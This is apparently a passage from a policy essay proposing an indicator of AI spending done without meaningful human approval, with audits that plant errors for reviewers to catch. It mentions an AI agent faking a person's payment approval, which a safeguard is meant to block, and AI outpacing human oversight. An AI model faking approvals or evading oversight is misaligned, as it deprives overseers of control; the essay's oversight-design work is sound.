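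Under a 2025 British act, a decision is solely automated if it is made without meaningful human involvement. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft guide to automated decision-making, explains that a reviewer should assess the decision while she can still change it, have the authority to change it, understand the system and its limits, and consider the data behind the result. Organisations should record how she was involved. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions unreviewed.

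These criteria rule out the first definition in the table, since a manager who only sets a budget never looks at a payment. They would also exclude many quick approvals, but the ICO judges reviews by quality and sets no minimum time. That suits a regulator investigating one employer, but an indicator needs a test that software can apply to hundreds of thousands of payments, and any such test will be cruder.

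*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) compares a person to a gate if the system needs their approval, and to a switch if they can only step in. The design counts only gates, because otherwise a company could claim that one employee watching a screen had approved every payment she did not stop.

A gate can also be a formality. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the bank making the final choice relies heavily on the score.

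Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too much. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws fall short on the quality of oversight. Neither sets a share of errors that reviewers must catch. Most company purchases would fall outside both laws, since buying office paper, for example, affects nobody's legal rights. The laws are therefore precedents for the definition of approval, but not for the indicator itself.

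### Do reviewers correct the machine or confirm it?

Most employers in the ICO's study of recruitment software believed that their managers made the decisions and the software only helped. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who reads the applications the software marked green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, although a person made the final click. Successful and unsuccessful applicants for the same job can therefore get different amounts of human attention.

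Companies' own accounts are more reassuring. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its output. It also says that many organisations call their systems "decision support", a label that keeps them outside the rules on automated decisions. The recruitment findings suggest such labels are unreliable, though the employers the ICO studied may not be typical.

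Experiments show that advice can override even expert judgement. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and about 45%.

Reviewers sometimes do better. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a fault made the software show some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the software when its score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's permission to depart from it. They also had other information about each family, which someone approving a stream of invoices may lack. The French data regulator CNIL (2024) warns that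 reviewers can make results worse by accepting suggestions blindly or rejecting them on principle.

The length of a review is therefore a weak sign of its quality and is easy to fake. A company could disable the approval button for the first 11 seconds. A test that plants errors for reviewers to catch is harder to evade. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends such tests, along with comparing how often reviewers overrule a machine with how often it is wrong.

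Under this approach, an auditor would add false requests to the approval queue, such as duplicate invoices or orders from suppliers that do not exist, and block any that employees approved. If c is the proportion that employees catch, the formula becomes

share = (S − cA) / T

If employees catch 90%, the company gets credit for $162 million of its $180 million in approvals, and its share is 6.9%. If they catch 40%, the credit falls to $72 million and the share rises to 11.4%. The share exceeds the 10% trigger when the catch rate falls below about 56%.

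This version no longer depends on an arbitrary number of seconds, but it adds sampling error. If employees catch 56 of 100 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be ten points higher or lower, which puts the company's share between 9.1% and 10.8%. Planting 1,000 errors would narrow the margin on the catch rate to about three points. The auditor would have to choose the errors, because the company would have a reason to pick obvious ones.

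### Records, auditors and duties

The company's audited accounts supply total spending. Payment companies could supply much of the rest if payments carried a label for AI involvement. Under AP2, the card network and the bank that issued the card receive a signal showing that an AI agent took part and whether a person was present. The consent screen must not run on a language model, which makes it harder for an agent to fake a person's approval.

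These records would cover only part of a large company's spending, because AP2 deals with purchases at a checkout and companies pay many suppliers by bank transfer after an invoice. EMVCo is considering an indicator that would identify card payments made by AI but has not developed it. A law would have to require a similar label on bank transfers. AP2 doesn't specify how long companies must keep the records, so the law would have to set that too.

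Only the company knows how its employees reviewed each payment, so an auditor would need access to its logs. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors the EU's own institutions, offers a model in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). The checklist, a non-binding self-assessment tool, suggests measuring how often reviewers override the system and how quickly they react, sampling perhaps 10% of the logs, and inviting independent audits. In this design, the regulator would choose the auditor, the company would pay for the audit, and any AI payment without a record of approval would count as unapproved.

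A company above 10% would have four duties:

- tell the regulator which AI systems can spend money, and how much
- give a named employee the power to stop them
- pay for a yearly audit with planted errors
- have staff do the purchasing without AI for one week a year

The last duty is to test whether people could take over the work again. The EDPS checklist includes a similar test, in which reviewers periodically make decisions without the system's help.

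None of the duties bans AI spending, because a number this rough can justify only light obligations. A ban would also give companies a stronger reason to fake human approvals. Britain similarly used to prohibit most automated decisions about people, as the EU still does, but now generally allows them with safeguards. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), these include telling people about the decision and letting them challenge it or ask for a person to intervene. An employer can accept those duties or have a person properly review every decision.

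### Changing the line and the definition

Nobody knows at what share people lose control of a company, so the 10% figure is a guess. The regulator could collect delegated-authority filings for two years, then set the trigger at a value that would produce no more cases than its auditors could handle.

A compute threshold catches too little as algorithms improve, but a trigger set at a fixed share of spending would catch more companies as AI spreads. If the unapproved share of a company's spending grew by half each year, it would rise from 3% to more than 10% in three years. More companies would then ask for a higher trigger, and raising it would hide the trend the indicator is meant to show. The regulator could therefore lower the trigger with a year's notice, but only the legislature could raise it, the reverse of the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July.

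The definition of approval would need its own review, perhaps every two years. If the ten-second test stopped predicting how many planted errors employees caught, the regulator could replace it. Companies would then report results from both the old and new tests for one year, so that readers could tell a change in behaviour from a change in method.

### The same design for benefit decisions

For a welfare agency, the early filter would be the number of claims a year in which an AI system may issue or recommend a decision. Officials could read this from regulations and software contracts before the system starts work. A filter based on money would miss software that refuses thousands of people without making a payment. Britain already has part of the necessary record, because central government departments must publish details of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting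 the public. The register of these tools listed more than 100 systems in November 2025, including one that scores risk in Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit.

The second-stage number would describe what officials do with the recommendations. From 2014, for example, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Warsaw civil rights group. Clerks were short of time, and some feared having to justify a change to their managers.

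A low rate of changed recommendations could also mean that the software was usually right. Two offices might each handle 100,000 claims a year and change 1,000 recommendations, or 1%.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 5,000 | 800 |
| Errors that officials corrected | 700 | 760 |
| Errors that officials passed to a senior colleague | 200 | 0 |
| Errors that officials accepted | 4,100 | 40 |
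| Correct recommendations that officials changed | 300 | 240 |

Officials in office A let through 82% of the errors, compared with 5% in office B. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes recording these four outcomes for software that reads financial documents, so that organisations can measure how well human review works instead of assuming that it does.

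To fill in the table, the agency has to know which recommendations were wrong. To find out, it could have another official decide a random sample of claims without seeing the software's advice or the first official's decision. In office A, a sample of 2,000 claims would contain about 100 wrong recommendations. The law could then require an outside review, and a re-examination of refused claims, wherever officials accepted more than half of the wrong recommendations.

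A rule that demanded only more changes would cause harm, because officials could meet it by overturning correct decisions. The EDPS also warns that a system that needs frequent human correction is badly designed and should not be in use. Even with a sound rule, the state would be judging itself, so the samples would have to come from a body independent of the ministry, such as a national audit office.

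### What the design cannot catch

Companies could avoid coverage by splitting up their activities. Suppose the law exempts organisations that spend less than $500 million, and a company moves its AI purchasing into a subsidiary that pays out $400 million a year. The subsidiary's unapproved share is 67.5%, but it is exempt, and the parent's share drops to zero. Counting the whole corporate group would close this gap. Leaving out payments within the group would stop companies from diluting the share with internal transfers, $800 million of which would lower it from 13.5% to 9.6%.

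Outside contractors are a harder problem. The company could pay a purchasing firm $300 million, with a director carefully approving each invoice, and let that firm's AI systems choose what to buy. Lawmakers could treat the contractor's decisions as the company's own, but they would have to distinguish outsourcing decisions from buying an ordinary service. Hiring a canteen operator whose software picks the vegetables would be a borderline case.

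Reviews could also become a formality, especially where payments are small. If the $150 million of quick approvals consisted of 300,000 payments of $500 each, checking each one for two minutes would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time employees. If the average payment were $20, the same check would need nearly 150 employees. Kulveit and colleagues expect that AI will work too fast and on too large a scale for close oversight, and that companies will try harder to evade a limit the more it costs them. They regard such limits mostly as stopgaps. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) also warns, from Britain's experience with "meaningful" involvement, that human review can become a "compliance device".

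Much of AI's influence involves no payment. In a survey by PYMNTS's research arm, 56% of consumers said they would let AI agents search for and compare products, but only 37% would let them authorise payments. Many people would therefore pay for things themselves after an AI system had narrowed their choice, and the indicator would record these purchases as human. The same happens when a manager picks from three suppliers that an AI system has shortlisted.

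The indicator misses almost all influence on elections and culture. If the company spent $2 million on political advertisements that an AI system wrote and aimed at particular voters, they would make up 0.1% of its spending, however many votes they changed. A news platform whose AI system decides what millions of people read could have a share of zero.
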